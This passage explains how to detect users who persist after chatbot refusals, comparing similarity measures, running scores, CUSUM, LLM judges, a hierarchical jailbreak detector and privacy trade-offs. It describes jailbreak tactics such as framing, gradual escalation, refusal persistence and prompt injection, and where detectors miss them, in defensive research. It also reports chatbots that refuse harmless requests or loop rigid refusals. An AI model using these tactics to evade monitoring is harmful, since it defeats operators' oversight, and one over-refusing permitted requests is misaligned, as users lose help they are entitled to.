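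Wrongly flagging replies as refusals is a bigger problem on a live service than in these tests, because real refusals are rare there. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sampled replies from two public collections of chatbot conversations and found that about 2.5% were refusals in LMSYS and fewer than 1% in WildChat. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are refusals, and a judge correctly flags 95 of them but also flags 2% of the other 9,900 (these rates are invented). It flags 293 replies, of which 198 are not refusals. An operator should therefore test the judge on a sample of the service's own traffic that keeps refusals at their natural frequency.

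### Recording what the chatbot refused

A refusal such as "I can't help with that" doesn't specify what "that" is, so the detector has to read the request and the reply together. A language model can do this and write a short record of what the chatbot refused to provide, the reason it gave, any alternative it offered, and the turn number.

The record should describe the content the chatbot withheld, because the user's wording may change completely, as it did when the crossword reader asked about wading birds. A useful test for any later message is whether a full answer would supply that content, as it would for the bird question.

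Each withheld item needs its own record. If the tenant asks for a letter and for the agency's opening hours, and the chatbot gives only the hours, the detector records only the letter. If the chatbot later also refuses to write a letter about a noisy neighbour, the thread contains two refusals but no repeated requests. A detector that counted refusals per thread would treat this tenant the same as one who had asked for the same letter twice.

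The record should include the reason for a refusal because it affects how to interpret a second try. A tenant who learns that the chatbot can't open her attachment and then pastes in the text is solving the problem the chatbot described. Li and colleagues found reasons of this kind in 1% of refusals, but they used only harmful prompts, so the share in ordinary traffic is probably higher.

### Comparing later messages with the refused request

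The simplest comparison counts shared words. If A and B are the sets of distinct words in two messages, their Jaccard similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two messages together. It runs from 0, when the messages share no words, to 1, when they use exactly the same ones.

Suppose the tenant's first message was "Write a letter to my landlord about the deposit", which has nine distinct words. After the refusal, she sends the same sentence with "firm" before "letter". The two messages share nine words and contain ten distinct words between them, so

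J = 9/10 = 0.90

If she instead writes "Draft a note asking the property owner for my money back", the new message has 11 distinct words, and only "a", "the" and "my" also appear in the first one. Together the messages contain 9 + 11 − 3 = 17 distinct words, so

J = 3/17 = 0.18

She wants the same thing both times. Meanwhile, "Write a letter to my landlord about the garden" scores 8/10 against the first message, although the policy allows letters about gardens. Word overlap is good at finding copies and light edits, but neither a high nor a low score proves whether the goal has changed.

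Matching runs of words instead of single words makes the measure stricter. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues used Jaccard similarity on trigrams, which are runs of three consecutive words or word-like units, to find edited versions of the same story prompt in WildChat (*The Garden of Forking Prompts*, 2026). They linked two prompts if the score was at least 0.5. The "firm" version of the letter request shares 5 trigrams out of 10 and scores only 0.5, just enough to be linked, because one inserted word breaks up the runs around it. The reworded version shares no trigrams, so it scores 0.

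Deshmukh and colleagues checked the method on 100 pairs of prompts, and their two annotators agreed with it every time. But they drew the 50 unmatched pairs at random from a very large collection, so few of them are likely to have been rewordings of the same request. The check suggests that the links the method makes are right, but gives little evidence about how many repeats the method misses.

Embedding similarity copes better with rewording. An embedding model turns a message into a vector, a list of numbers, and gives messages with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

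cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is calculated by multiplying the vectors number by number, adding up the products, and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the first request for the letter has the vector (3, 4) and the reworded one has (4, 3), their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If a question about bin collection has the vector (4, −3), its similarity to the first request is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0.

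Cosine similarity has no natural cut-off, so an operator has to choose one using labelled pairs of messages. Embeddings also mix topic with goal, so a question about when landlords must return deposits would probably score high against the refused letter, although the chatbot may answer it.

Both measures fail on very short follow-ups. "Please just do it" shares no words with the first letter request, and its meaning depends entirely on what came before. A language-model judge can handle such messages if it receives the new message together with the record and the turns since the refusal. The operator can ask it whether a full answer would supply the withheld content, and what has changed since the last request. The judge is slower and more expensive than a similarity score, but if refusals are as rare as they were in LMSYS and WildChat, it is practical to run it on every user message after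 a refusal.

The judge makes mistakes and sometimes doesn't answer. Li and colleagues' judge refused to label 0.5% of replies. A detector should mark such cases as unknown, because treating them as harmless may make it miss some of the most serious conversations.

### A safer request that looks like a repeat

A detector can also make the opposite error and treat a safer request as a repeat. Suppose the letting agency's chatbot declines to write the letter but offers to explain what one should cover. The tenant accepts and asks, "What should a letter to my landlord about the deposit cover?" This message shares eight words with her first request, and the two contain 12 distinct words in total, so their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. A real repeat scored only 0.18, so word overlap ranks a question the chatbot invited far above it. Embeddings may not fix this, because both messages are about the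 same letter.

If the record from the earlier step includes the chatbot's offer, the judge can avoid this error more easily by first checking whether the user is accepting the offer.

However, a narrower request can still ask for content the policy forbids. For example, the tenant might ask for just the paragraph that demands the money. A similarity cut-off can't distinguish this from a narrower request that is allowed, so the judge has to compare the likely answer with the withheld content.

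### Six kinds of follow-up

Once the detector has determined whether the goal is the same, it can label what the user did. The examples below all come after the letting agency's refusal.

| Kind of follow-up | Example | Another attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | The tenant sends the first message again, perhaps with a word added | Yes |
| Added reason | "My tenancy ends on Friday, so please write it" | Yes |
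| New frame | "Draft a note asking the property owner for my money back" | Yes |
| Narrower request | "What should the letter cover?" | Only if the answer would include withheld content |
| Complaint | "That isn't much help" | No |
| Abandonment | She asks about bin collection, or writes nothing more | No |

When a repeated request comes with an added reason, the detector should also record which persuasion tactic from the previous section it uses. One message can fit several rows. If the tenant complains and asks for the letter again, the message is both a complaint and another attempt. Frustration alone shouldn't add to the count, since someone can object to a refusal without trying to get round it.

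Abandonment is the hardest to observe live. A user who stops writing may have given up, found the letter elsewhere or taken a break. The detector can record a change of topic immediately, but silence is informative only after some time, and even then the reason for it remains unclear.

Users often ask again in ordinary conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted user messages in WildChat into initial requests and four kinds of follow-up. Users tried again with feedback on the previous reply in 26.51% of all messages and without feedback in 4.77%, which together make up about 43% of follow-ups. Refusals are rare in WildChat, so most of these retries must have followed an ordinary answer. The detector should therefore look for repeats only after a refusal, and even then the user may just be clarifying what she meant.

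### When the chatbot repeats itself too

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies "refusal looping", in which a chatbot keeps giving the same rigid refusal while the user is still trying to engage. In one exchange it describes, a user gives new reasons for not caring about a theft, and the chatbot replies with the same sentence each time.

The researchers generated 2,980 dialogues from 298 ethically or emotionally difficult scenarios, using five chatbots and two versions of a simulated user. A language model wrote the user's messages, following a personality profile drawn from an existing dialogue. In one version, a script also made the user gradually more confrontational, and finally weary and detached. Another language model labelled the dialogues for refusal looping and seven other kinds of breakdown. The table gives the share of dialogues with refusal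 looping.

| Chatbot | Profile only | With scripted escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmo-3B | 25.0% | 23.5% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 46.1% | 45.3% |
| Emotional-llama-8B | 62.5% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.1% | 10.1% |

Scripted escalation made breakdowns of some kind more common in every chatbot, but it didn't increase refusal looping in any of them. Looping seems to depend more on the chatbot than on how angry the user becomes. All five models are old, so the percentages probably don't describe current products.

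The labels are also uncertain. Three people reviewed 100 sampled dialogues and judged 92% of the annotations appropriate by majority vote, but their agreement beyond chance was low (Fleiss' kappa 0.26). The labelling instructions required repeated rigid refusals but not identical wording, so the wording may have varied within some of the loops.

Deng and colleagues conclude that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the user either escalates or stops interacting. This is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it. Some of the escalation was scripted, and the simulation produced a user message at every turn, so no user could leave early. Li and colleagues suggest that the reason a chatbot gives for refusing may affect whether users revise a request or merely rephrase it, but they didn't test this on users either.

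A detector can easily record whether two refusals are nearly identical, for example by calculating their Jaccard similarity. If a tenant asks again after the chatbot has repeated an unexplained refusal, she may be trying to find out what the problem is. If she asks again after the chatbot has explained the rule and offered an adviser's phone number, she is more clearly pressing for something she knows it won't provide.

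### Counts a detector can keep

The labels are more useful when the detector counts them for each withheld item. Suppose the tenant asks for the letter at turn 1 and the chatbot refuses at turns 2, 4 and 6. The counts after each of her later messages are as follows.

| User turn | Kind of follow-up | Refusals so far | Attempts since the first refusal | Has the goal changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
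| 3 | Same words, with "firm" added | 1 | 1 | No |
| 5 | New frame | 2 | 2 | No |
| 7 | Accepts the chatbot's offer | 3 | 2 | Yes |

At turn 7, the number of attempts stays at 2 because the tenant is no longer asking for the letter. A detector that used word overlap with a cut-off of 0.5 would also count 2, but it would miss the repeat at turn 5 and count the harmless question at turn 7. A reviewer who saw only the total wouldn't notice these errors, so the detector should record which turns it counted.

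Other useful values are how many turns have passed since the last refusal, how many different reasons the user has added, how many near-identical refusals the chatbot has given, and whether it eventually supplied the withheld content.

Errors build up as the thread gets longer. Suppose, with made-up rates, that a detector recognises the first refusal 90% of the time and each repeat 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will record both of the tenant's repeats in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 58% of such threads. No published study appears to measure the whole procedure on real conversations. Any system that uses the counts should allow for some of them being wrong.

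### Where the detector loses track

The detector may not receive the whole conversation, because long threads can exceed the amount of text a model can read at once. A service that drops the oldest turns may drop the refusal. If the detector has stored its record separately, it can still recognise the repeat. But the record is a kind of summary, and Tannenbaum's results suggest that even good summaries leave out important context.

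A matching request is weaker evidence of persistence after a long gap. If the tenant asks for the letter again three weeks later in the same words, she may have forgotten the refusal, or the agency may have changed its policy. An operator can let records expire or give old ones less weight. If records expire too soon, the system will miss users who wait before trying again, but keeping them longer means it will treat some fresh questions as repeats.

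An account doesn't always correspond to one person. If two flatmates who share a login each ask for the letter once, the detector will count a repeated request that neither made. One person can also appear to be several. Deshmukh and colleagues found very similar prompts under different hashed IP addresses (scrambled versions of the users' network addresses). They thought the most likely explanation was one person using several networks, so they merged the addresses into "inferred users". They acknowledge that different people may have copied a prompt from the same forum, in which case merging would treat strangers as one person. This error is tolerable in a study of story writing but more serious if it adds to someone's risk score.

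Repeated requests in new threads are probably the largest gap in detection. When Deshmukh and colleagues linked each edited prompt to the earlier one it most resembled, 94.2% of the earlier prompts were in a different thread. They counted only rewrites of whole story prompts, not requests within a conversation such as "make it about a cat", so the share for all repeated requests must be lower. Their users also mostly wanted stories. Still, the figure shows that people often start again in a new thread for ordinary reasons, and that a detector limited to one thread would miss nearly all repetition of this kind.

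### What linking threads would gain and cost

If the tenant asks for the letter in three separate threads and the chatbot refuses each time, a detector that links the threads records two further attempts after the first refusal. A detector that checks each thread separately records none.

Published evidence on the benefit comes mostly from a different setting. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that uses embeddings to group related requests from different accounts. In simulated traffic, it caught coordinated misuse by AI agents about 30% earlier than a monitor limited to one context, but the advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

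A service has to keep something from earlier threads to link them to later ones. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. The loss of privacy depends on what the service keeps, for how long, and who can read it.

One option is to keep no record about the account. In *The Violation State* (2026), a tester repeatedly triggered copyright refusals in 30 ChatGPT sessions and saw no sign that earlier sessions affected later ones. The study notes that keeping sessions separate protects privacy and prevents a mistaken flag from carrying over, but may miss systematic attempts to get around refusals. The tester could see only ChatGPT's replies, so would have missed any flag that didn't change them.

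OpenAI has since begun keeping the short safety notes described earlier. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* quotes the company as saying it uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Notes with such a narrow purpose reveal less about most users, but they wouldn't help the letting agency, whose rule about deposit letters doesn't concern serious harm.

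Another option is to keep the conversations themselves for a limited time. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、ゼロデータ保持を維持する新安全技術 30日保持のAnthropicと異なるアプローチ* (2026), Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for its high-performance models. Investigators can then check the full text to see whether two requests match. But the heads of Microsoft and Palantir, among others, expressed concern about the policy.

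In August 2026, OpenAI announced a third approach, Private Safety Processing, for business customers whose prompts and replies it doesn't retain. The existing safeguards for these customers evaluate each request individually, while the new system looks for patterns across related interactions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026). The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or, in a planned version, on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer controls. Mynavi News reports that the system is meant to detect, among other things, users who test safeguards over several conversations. If it finds a risk, OpenAI's staff receive a signal indicating the type of activity, but not the text.

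To detect only repeated requests, a service might need to store just what the chatbot withheld, with a date and a count. This is much less than a full transcript, but it could still be sensitive. A list of everything a chatbot has refused to tell someone about their health or marriage may reveal more than the rest of their conversations.

When threads are linked, a detector that mistakes a safer request for a repeat in one thread can also count the extra attempt against the user in the next. Correcting this requires someone who can read both messages, and under OpenAI's system that is the customer. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* reports that OpenAI has said little about how it will handle false positives, except that customers can investigate alerts in their own systems and share information if they want to appeal. A customer who appeals may therefore have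 to show OpenAI some of the text that the system was designed to keep from the company.

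## How a whole conversation is turned into a score

An operator has to combine tactic labels and counts of repeated requests into one number and compare it with a threshold before acting on them. The number can come from a short formula, a language model that reads the transcript, or a neural network trained on labelled conversations. Researchers have also tried less direct signals, namely the path a conversation takes through embedding space and the gradients it produces inside a language model.

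### A running score

The simplest formula gives each user message a risk between 0 and 1 and adds it to a fading total:

S(t) = 0.7 S(t−1) + x(t)

Here x(t) is the risk of the user's t-th message, and S(t) is the score after that message, starting from S(0) = 0. Each message's risk is added to 70% of the previous score, so earlier messages count for less as the conversation continues.

Suppose an escape-room company's chatbot may describe the rooms but not give away solutions. A customer sends four messages, and a classifier rates the risk of each (the ratings are invented).

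| User message | Risk | Carried over | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard is the lighthouse room? | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Which puzzle do most groups get stuck on? | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| What do those groups usually overlook? | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Is the last key near the bookshelf? | 0.5 | 0.54 | 1.04 |

With a threshold of 1.0, the detector flags the conversation at the fourth message, although no message has a risk above 0.5. A filter that checked each message separately against a threshold of 0.6 would have flagged none of the four.

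Now suppose another customer is planning a birthday party. She mentions the puzzles in every message, and the classifier rates each one 0.31. If the risk stays at x, the score climbs towards

x / (1 − 0.7) = 0.31 / 0.3 = 1.03

and it crosses 1.0 at her tenth message, which is no more suspicious than her first. The same thing eventually happens at any steady risk above 0.30, while at 0.30 or below it never does. An operator who sets the threshold at 1.0 has therefore also set a limit of 0.30 per message for long conversations, perhaps without noticing.

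Small errors in the ratings matter a lot near that limit. *THRD* rates each turn from 1 to 5 before combining the ratings over time, and tests three additions to the rating instructions meant to improve the ratings' calibration. One states that a sensitive word alone doesn't indicate risk and lists riskier patterns. A longer version also tells the model to consider a harmless and a harmful reading, and to choose the lower rating unless there is concrete evidence for the harmful one. The shortest only tells the model to look at the request's structure instead of individual words.

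### Averages, peaks and baselines

Averaging the message scores would stop the total from growing with length, but it would also stop repeated suspicious messages from adding up. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proves this for a weighted average in which the last message counts twice as much as the first. If every message has a risk of 0.5, the average is 0.5 after one message and still 0.5 after twenty. The four escape-room messages average 0.40 with these weights.

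Averaging can help when scores are noisy. Cunningham and colleagues train a probe, a very small classifier that runs on the chatbot's internal activations, to score a reply at each token (a word or part of a word). During training they average the scores over a sliding window of tokens, so that one odd token can't make a whole reply look harmful.

For whole conversations, Corll starts from the highest risk and adds to it:

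score = peak + 0.45 m + 0.15 (k − 1) + bonuses

Here m is the share of messages that match any suspicious pattern, and k is the number of different pattern categories that appear. The system flags a conversation if its score is 0.7 or higher. If all four messages in a conversation match one category with a risk of 0.5, the score is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. If only one of the four matches, with a risk of 0.3, the score is 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.41.

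m is a share, so the score doesn't rise just because the conversation gets longer. But the formula works only if most ordinary messages have a risk of exactly 0. Corll's system meets this condition because it looks for listed phrases, which most messages don't contain. A classifier that gave every message at least a small risk would make m equal to 1 in every conversation.

Corll also adds a bonus of 0.7 when several user messages in a row are nearly identical, which is enough on its own to flag a conversation. The formula doesn't check whether the chatbot refused anything in between. Someone who keeps pasting in a slightly edited paragraph for proofreading could therefore get the same bonus as someone who keeps repeating a refused request.

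In Corll's test, the formula caught 534 of 588 harmful conversations (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless ones (1.2%). Nearly all the harmless conversations came from WildChat. These figures probably overstate the formula's accuracy, because Corll assembled 579 of the harmful conversations from sentences in an existing collection of jailbreak prompts, so they contained the kind of phrasing that the system searches for. The formula caught none of the harmful conversations in two other datasets, where they used ordinary wording. Corll reports tuning the formula on separate data, but the plot of the tuning results shows the same numbers of conversations as the final test, so the tuning and test data may overlap.

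The tuning also shows how artificial test data can make a setting look important. When Corll raised the weight on m from 0.375 to 0.400, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%. Two of the pattern categories carry a risk of 0.3, so a conversation that matches one of them in every message scores 0.3 plus the weight. At a weight of 0.4, that score reaches the 0.7 threshold, so a group of similar test conversations crossed it at once. Real conversations vary more, so a jump this sharp is unlikely on a live service.

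The birthday customer's problem has another solution, which is to subtract the risk that a harmless conversation normally has. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, do this with CUSUM, a method from 1954 for noticing when a series of measurements has shifted. They first convert each risk to log-odds, L(t) = ln(x(t) / (1 − x(t))), and then calculate

G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + L(t) − κ)

where κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. The score can't fall below 0, so a long harmless opening doesn't earn the user credit that would hide later risk.

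If the average risk in harmless escape-room conversations is 0.31, then κ = ln(0.31/0.69) = −0.80. The first customer's four messages give scores of 0, 0.39, 0.79 and 1.59. The birthday customer's score stays at 0 however long she writes. The next table compares the two methods, with an invented threshold of 1.5 for CUSUM.

| Risks | Running score, threshold 1.0 | CUSUM, threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
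| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | Flags at message 4 | Flags at message 4 |
| 0.31 every time | Flags at message 10 | Never flags |
| 0.35 every time | Flags at message 6 | Flags at message 9 |

The last row shows that the flaw still occurs with CUSUM, but under different conditions. Any conversation that stays slightly above the baseline will cross the threshold if it goes on long enough, so a customer with an unusually puzzle-heavy party plan could still be flagged. The baseline also has to match the service, since ordinary questions to a pharmacy's chatbot probably have a higher average risk than those to a bakery's.

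When Yan and colleagues removed CUSUM from their detector, the false-positive rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%, but recall rose from 88.7% to 93.8%. CUSUM therefore reduces false positives partly by flagging fewer conversations overall, including attacks. Their harmless conversations were also unusually clean. GPT-4o wrote them on the same topics as the attacks, and the researchers regenerated any that a safety classifier flagged, which removed the ones most likely to cause false alarms.

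### A language model that reads the transcript

A formula that adds up each message's risk score ignores the connections between messages. When the escape-room customer asks about the bookshelf, she may be guessing at the answer to her previous question, but the formula's only inputs are 0.4 and then 0.5. A language model can read the whole transcript and judge whether the messages are related.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes one way to score a whole conversation. An AI judge receives general instructions, a detailed written definition of one category of content, and the full conversation. The instructions require it to treat the conversation as data and ignore any attempt inside it to change the judge's role. The judge then gives its main evidence in under 200 characters, marks intent and content separately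 as 0 or 1, and rates its confidence from 1 to 5.

The study counts a conversation as positive if either mark, intent or content, is 1. An operator would do better to record the two marks separately, since intent alone suggests a failed attempt, while content alone may mean that the chatbot gave a solution nobody had asked for. Confidence ratings are also too coarse to control precisely how many conversations are flagged. If 3% of harmless conversations receive the highest rating, an operator who can only review 1% cannot set a stricter threshold.

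*TRACE* trains a chatbot to make such a judgment before each of its own replies. The chatbot first names any manipulation cues in the conversation, from a list of 11 that includes authority claims and emotional pressure. It then makes the best case for a harmless reading and for a harmful one, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. Making both cases is meant to keep it from settling on one reading too early and then looking for reasons to support that reading. Finally, it gives the 1-to-5 score described earlier. It answers normally at 1 or 2, answers cautiously at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.

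Training penalizes a score one point too low twice as heavily as a score one point too high, and it penalizes errors of two points or more most heavily. This makes sense if missing harm is worse than being too cautious, but it pushes scores up in doubtful cases, which will include many honest users. To counter this, the training data included 600 conversations with harmless requests about sensitive topics. After training, the chatbot complied with 93.3% of requests in tests of excessive refusal, so about one harmless request in fifteen still didn't get a full answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, supplied the cues and scores that the chatbot learned from, so any systematic mistakes in those labels probably carried over.

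Reading every transcript with a large model is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues reduce the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier reads everything and sends about 10% of traffic to a better one. In one version, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run as the better one, so the cascade costs roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as using the better classifier on everything. Many false alarms are acceptable from the cheap classifier because it doesn't block anyone. But any harmful conversations it misses never reach the better classifier, which limits the cascade's recall.

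### The hierarchical detector

Hu and colleagues built a much smaller model specifically for scoring conversations. Its two parts work on single turns and on the whole conversation.

The first part, a multilingual text encoder, marks each turn as coming from the user or the chatbot and reads up to 256 tokens of it. It produces a vector of 768 numbers that summarizes the turn, and a vector for each token. At this point the encoder has no information about the other turns, so if the escape-room customer writes "What about the other one?", the summary doesn't include what "the other one" refers to.

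The second part lines up the summaries of as many as 24 turns. It adds information about each turn's position and speaker, and puts a blank summary at the front to collect evidence about the whole conversation. It then applies self-attention, which updates each summary with a weighted average of all the summaries. The network calculates the weights from the content. Suppose it gives three turns relevance scores of 0, 0 and 2. It converts them into weights by taking e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

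1/9.39 = 0.11, 1/9.39 = 0.11, 7.39/9.39 = 0.79

A plain average would give each turn a weight of 0.33. With self-attention, the model can connect a question at turn 9 directly to the refusal at turn 4, even if the turns between them are about something unrelated, such as parking.

Summaries leave out details, so the detector also uses cross-attention, which works the same way but takes its weighted average over the individual tokens from every turn. If the summaries suggest that turn 9 repeats a refused request, cross-attention can find the words that the two turns share. Each of the model's four layers uses both kinds of attention.

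A final pooling step takes one more weighted average over the turns and adds it to the summary of the whole conversation. The model turns the result into two numbers, one for "safe" and one for "jailbreak", then converts them into the probability p(C). In the main test, the detector flagged a conversation when p(C) was at least 0.50.

Processing the turns separately takes much less computation than processing the conversation as one long text. In one long text, self-attention compares every token with every other. For 24 turns of 256 tokens, that is 6,144², or about 37.7 million pairs per layer. Comparing tokens only within their own turn reduces this to 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million. The second part adds more comparisons, but far fewer than the number avoided.

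### What Hu and colleagues trained it on

The training set has 98,626 conversations, of which 50,287 are safe and 48,339 are jailbreaks. The safe ones include ordinary dialogues from four public collections and hard negatives made for this training set. Hu and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into eight categories.

| Category | What the user does | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing and disguise | Gives the request a legitimate-looking role, purpose or story | 24,392 | 50.5% |
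| Escalating manipulation | Asks for slightly more each time in a short conversation | 9,839 | 20.4% |
| Gradual escalation | Starts on a harmless topic and moves towards a harmful one | 4,986 | 10.3% |
| Refusal persistence | Rephrases a request after the chatbot refuses it | 4,657 | 9.6% |
| Task decomposition | Splits the request into parts | 2,095 | 4.3% |
| Prompt injection and other strategies | Tries to override the chatbot's instructions, among other things | 1,214 | 2.5% |
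| Sudden insertion | Makes one harmful request in an otherwise harmless conversation | 903 | 1.9% |
| Context narrowing | Asks the chatbot to turn an earlier discussion into harmful content | 253 | 0.5% |

These counts don't measure how well each approach works. Under the labelling rule described earlier, every jailbreak in the training data contains harmful output, so all 4,657 cases of refusal persistence are successes by definition. The paper doesn't give the total number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate. Persistence would have worked 93% of the time if there were 5,000 attempts, but less than 1% of the time if there were 500,000.

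The labelling rule counts a conversation as safe if the chatbot kept refusing, so the detector may learn signs that the chatbot is giving in as well as signs that the user is persisting. An operator who wants to find users who keep trying and failing would need different labels.

### Results and ablations

Hu and colleagues compared their detector with several language models on 14,038 test conversations. Three of the comparisons used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. In one, the model received only the last four turns. In the other two, it received the whole conversation and gave separate yes-or-no answers about the user's intent, the potential harm and known jailbreak patterns, and the researchers combined the answers.

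| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, at least two answers positive | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, at least one answer positive | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Hu and colleagues' detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |

The hierarchical detector missed 465 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 231 safe conversations, while Claude Opus 4.7 missed about 1,270 and wrongly flagged about 475. Of the two Llama versions that combined answers, the one that accepted a single positive answer caught more jailbreaks but raised nearly twice as many false alarms as the other.

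To find out which parts of the detector matter, Hu and colleagues removed them one at a time, a procedure called ablation.

| Version | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Self-attention only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Cross-attention only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Plain average of the turn summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |

The plain average had the lowest recall. Hu and colleagues say this is because it gives every turn the same weight, so a few suspicious turns get lost among many ordinary ones. Self-attention accounts for most of the improvement in recall. Adding cross-attention mainly reduces false alarms, from about 416 to 231. This may be because an honest lesson and an escalating attack can have a similar overall shape, and the exact words help tell them apart.

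Changing the number of layers mattered much less. Recall was between 89.8% and 92.1% for models with one to five layers, and it didn't rise steadily with each added layer. The four-layer model did best on the test set. If Hu and colleagues chose it for that reason, the headline figures are slightly too high.

Hu and colleagues also examined which turns received the most attention in 500 jailbreaks and 500 safe conversations. In the safe ones, the first three turns got about 40% of the self-attention, while in the jailbreaks it was spread more evenly and later turns got relatively more. They interpret this as evidence that the model detects escalation. But a short conversation has no late turns, and they don't report matching the two groups by length, so part of the difference may be due to the jailbreaks being longer.

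### How far the test supports the result

All four authors work for Zscaler, a security company with a commercial interest in detection, though that doesn't make the results wrong. The test also favours their detector in several ways.

The main concern is that 6,665 of the 8,182 safe test conversations (81%) come from UltraChat, WildChat, ShareGPT and OASST2, the same four collections that supplied much of the safe training data. Among other checks, Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that matched a training conversation in full or shared its first or last user message. This prevents the detector from relying on memorised conversations, but it can still learn each collection's typical style and topics. The Claude models didn't get this advantage from this training set, and the detector wouldn't have it on a new service's traffic.

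The paper doesn't break down the 231 false alarms by source. The other 1,517 safe conversations include the hard negatives and discussions of sensitive topics. The false-positive rate for that group could be at most 15%, if it contained all the false alarms, and would be 2.8% if they were spread evenly across all the safe conversations. An operator whose users often discuss sensitive topics needs to know which figure is closer to the truth. Even a rate of 2.8% could produce more false alarms than correct ones on a live service, where harmful conversations are rare.

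The source list marks 3,211 of the 5,856 jailbreaks as generated too, including most of the escalation examples. Generated conversations often share a style, especially if similar programs wrote the training and test sets. Real users may make typing mistakes, change their minds or stop for an hour, and a detector trained mostly on tidy examples may be less accurate on their conversations.

The test gives almost no direct evidence about how well the detector catches refusal persistence. None of the test's sources is named for this category, and the paper reports no results by category. Some conversations may include repeated requests after a refusal, but their number is unknown, so the 92.1% can't be taken as the detector's recall for people who keep asking.

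The detector also reads only the last 24 turns, and the longest test conversation has 102. It can therefore miss an early refusal unless the operator keeps the separate record described in the previous section.

### The path through embedding space

With one embedding per message, a conversation becomes a series of points. If harmful conversations tend to move steadily towards a forbidden topic, their paths might have a recognisable shape. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, tested whether this shape predicts which jailbreak attempts succeed.

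Suppose a conversation has embeddings v1 to vN. Its path length L is the sum of the distances between consecutive messages, and its displacement D is the distance from the first message to the last:

L = ‖v2 − v1‖ + ‖v3 − v2‖ + ... + ‖vN − vN−1‖

D = ‖vN − v1‖

Directness is D divided by L (Ozmen and Majumdar add a tiny constant to L to avoid dividing by zero). With two-number vectors, a conversation that goes from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and then (6, 8) has L = 10 and D = 10, so its directness is 1. If it goes from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and then (3, 0), L is 9 and D is 3, so its directness is 0.33. Ozmen and Majumdar also measured changes in speed, returns to earlier areas and the timing of unusual jumps, and gave all these features to simple classifiers.

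One study used 7,525 automated jailbreak attempts against four models, and 69.6% of the attempts succeeded. Its classifiers told successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.991, but they were mostly measuring how long the conversation lasted. The program making the attempts stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 rounds on average (a round is one user message and one reply), and continued for all eight rounds when it failed. Removing the number of rounds from the features made no difference, because a longer conversation also has a longer path.

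To correct for this, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the first six rounds of the 2,926 conversations that lasted at least that long. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the embedding method and classifier. Even with the best combination, only 32% of the attempts predicted to succeed did, compared with 21.9% of all attempts in this group.

They estimate how much of the original result came from length by converting each AUROC into a distance d between the two groups:

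AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 gives d = 3.35, and 0.70 gives d = 0.74. If the features are normally distributed and length is independent of shape within each group, the squared distances add up. The part due to length is then 3.35² − 0.74² = 10.7, or about 95% of the total of 11.2. Real conversations won't meet these assumptions exactly, but length clearly accounts for most of the apparent accuracy.

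The remaining signal does appear early. With only the first two rounds, the AUROC was 0.61. Llama Guard 4, a harmful-content classifier, scored 0.57 with six rounds and 0.49 with four. A path score might therefore add a little information before a chatbot has said anything harmful.

It isn't yet evidence for a detector, though, because every conversation in the study was an attack. The classifiers learned to separate successful attempts from failed ones, but not to separate either from an honest customer's increasingly detailed questions about a puzzle. The study also provides little evidence about persistence after refusals. When the attacking program backed out of an exchange after a refusal and tried again, the record kept only the later try, so many of the repeated requests are missing from the paths.

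### Gradients and the effect of added context

Gradient-based detection analyzes a message using a language model's gradient. The model's output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and the gradient measures how a small change in each one would affect the model's error on a chosen piece of text. Developers normally use the gradient to train the model.

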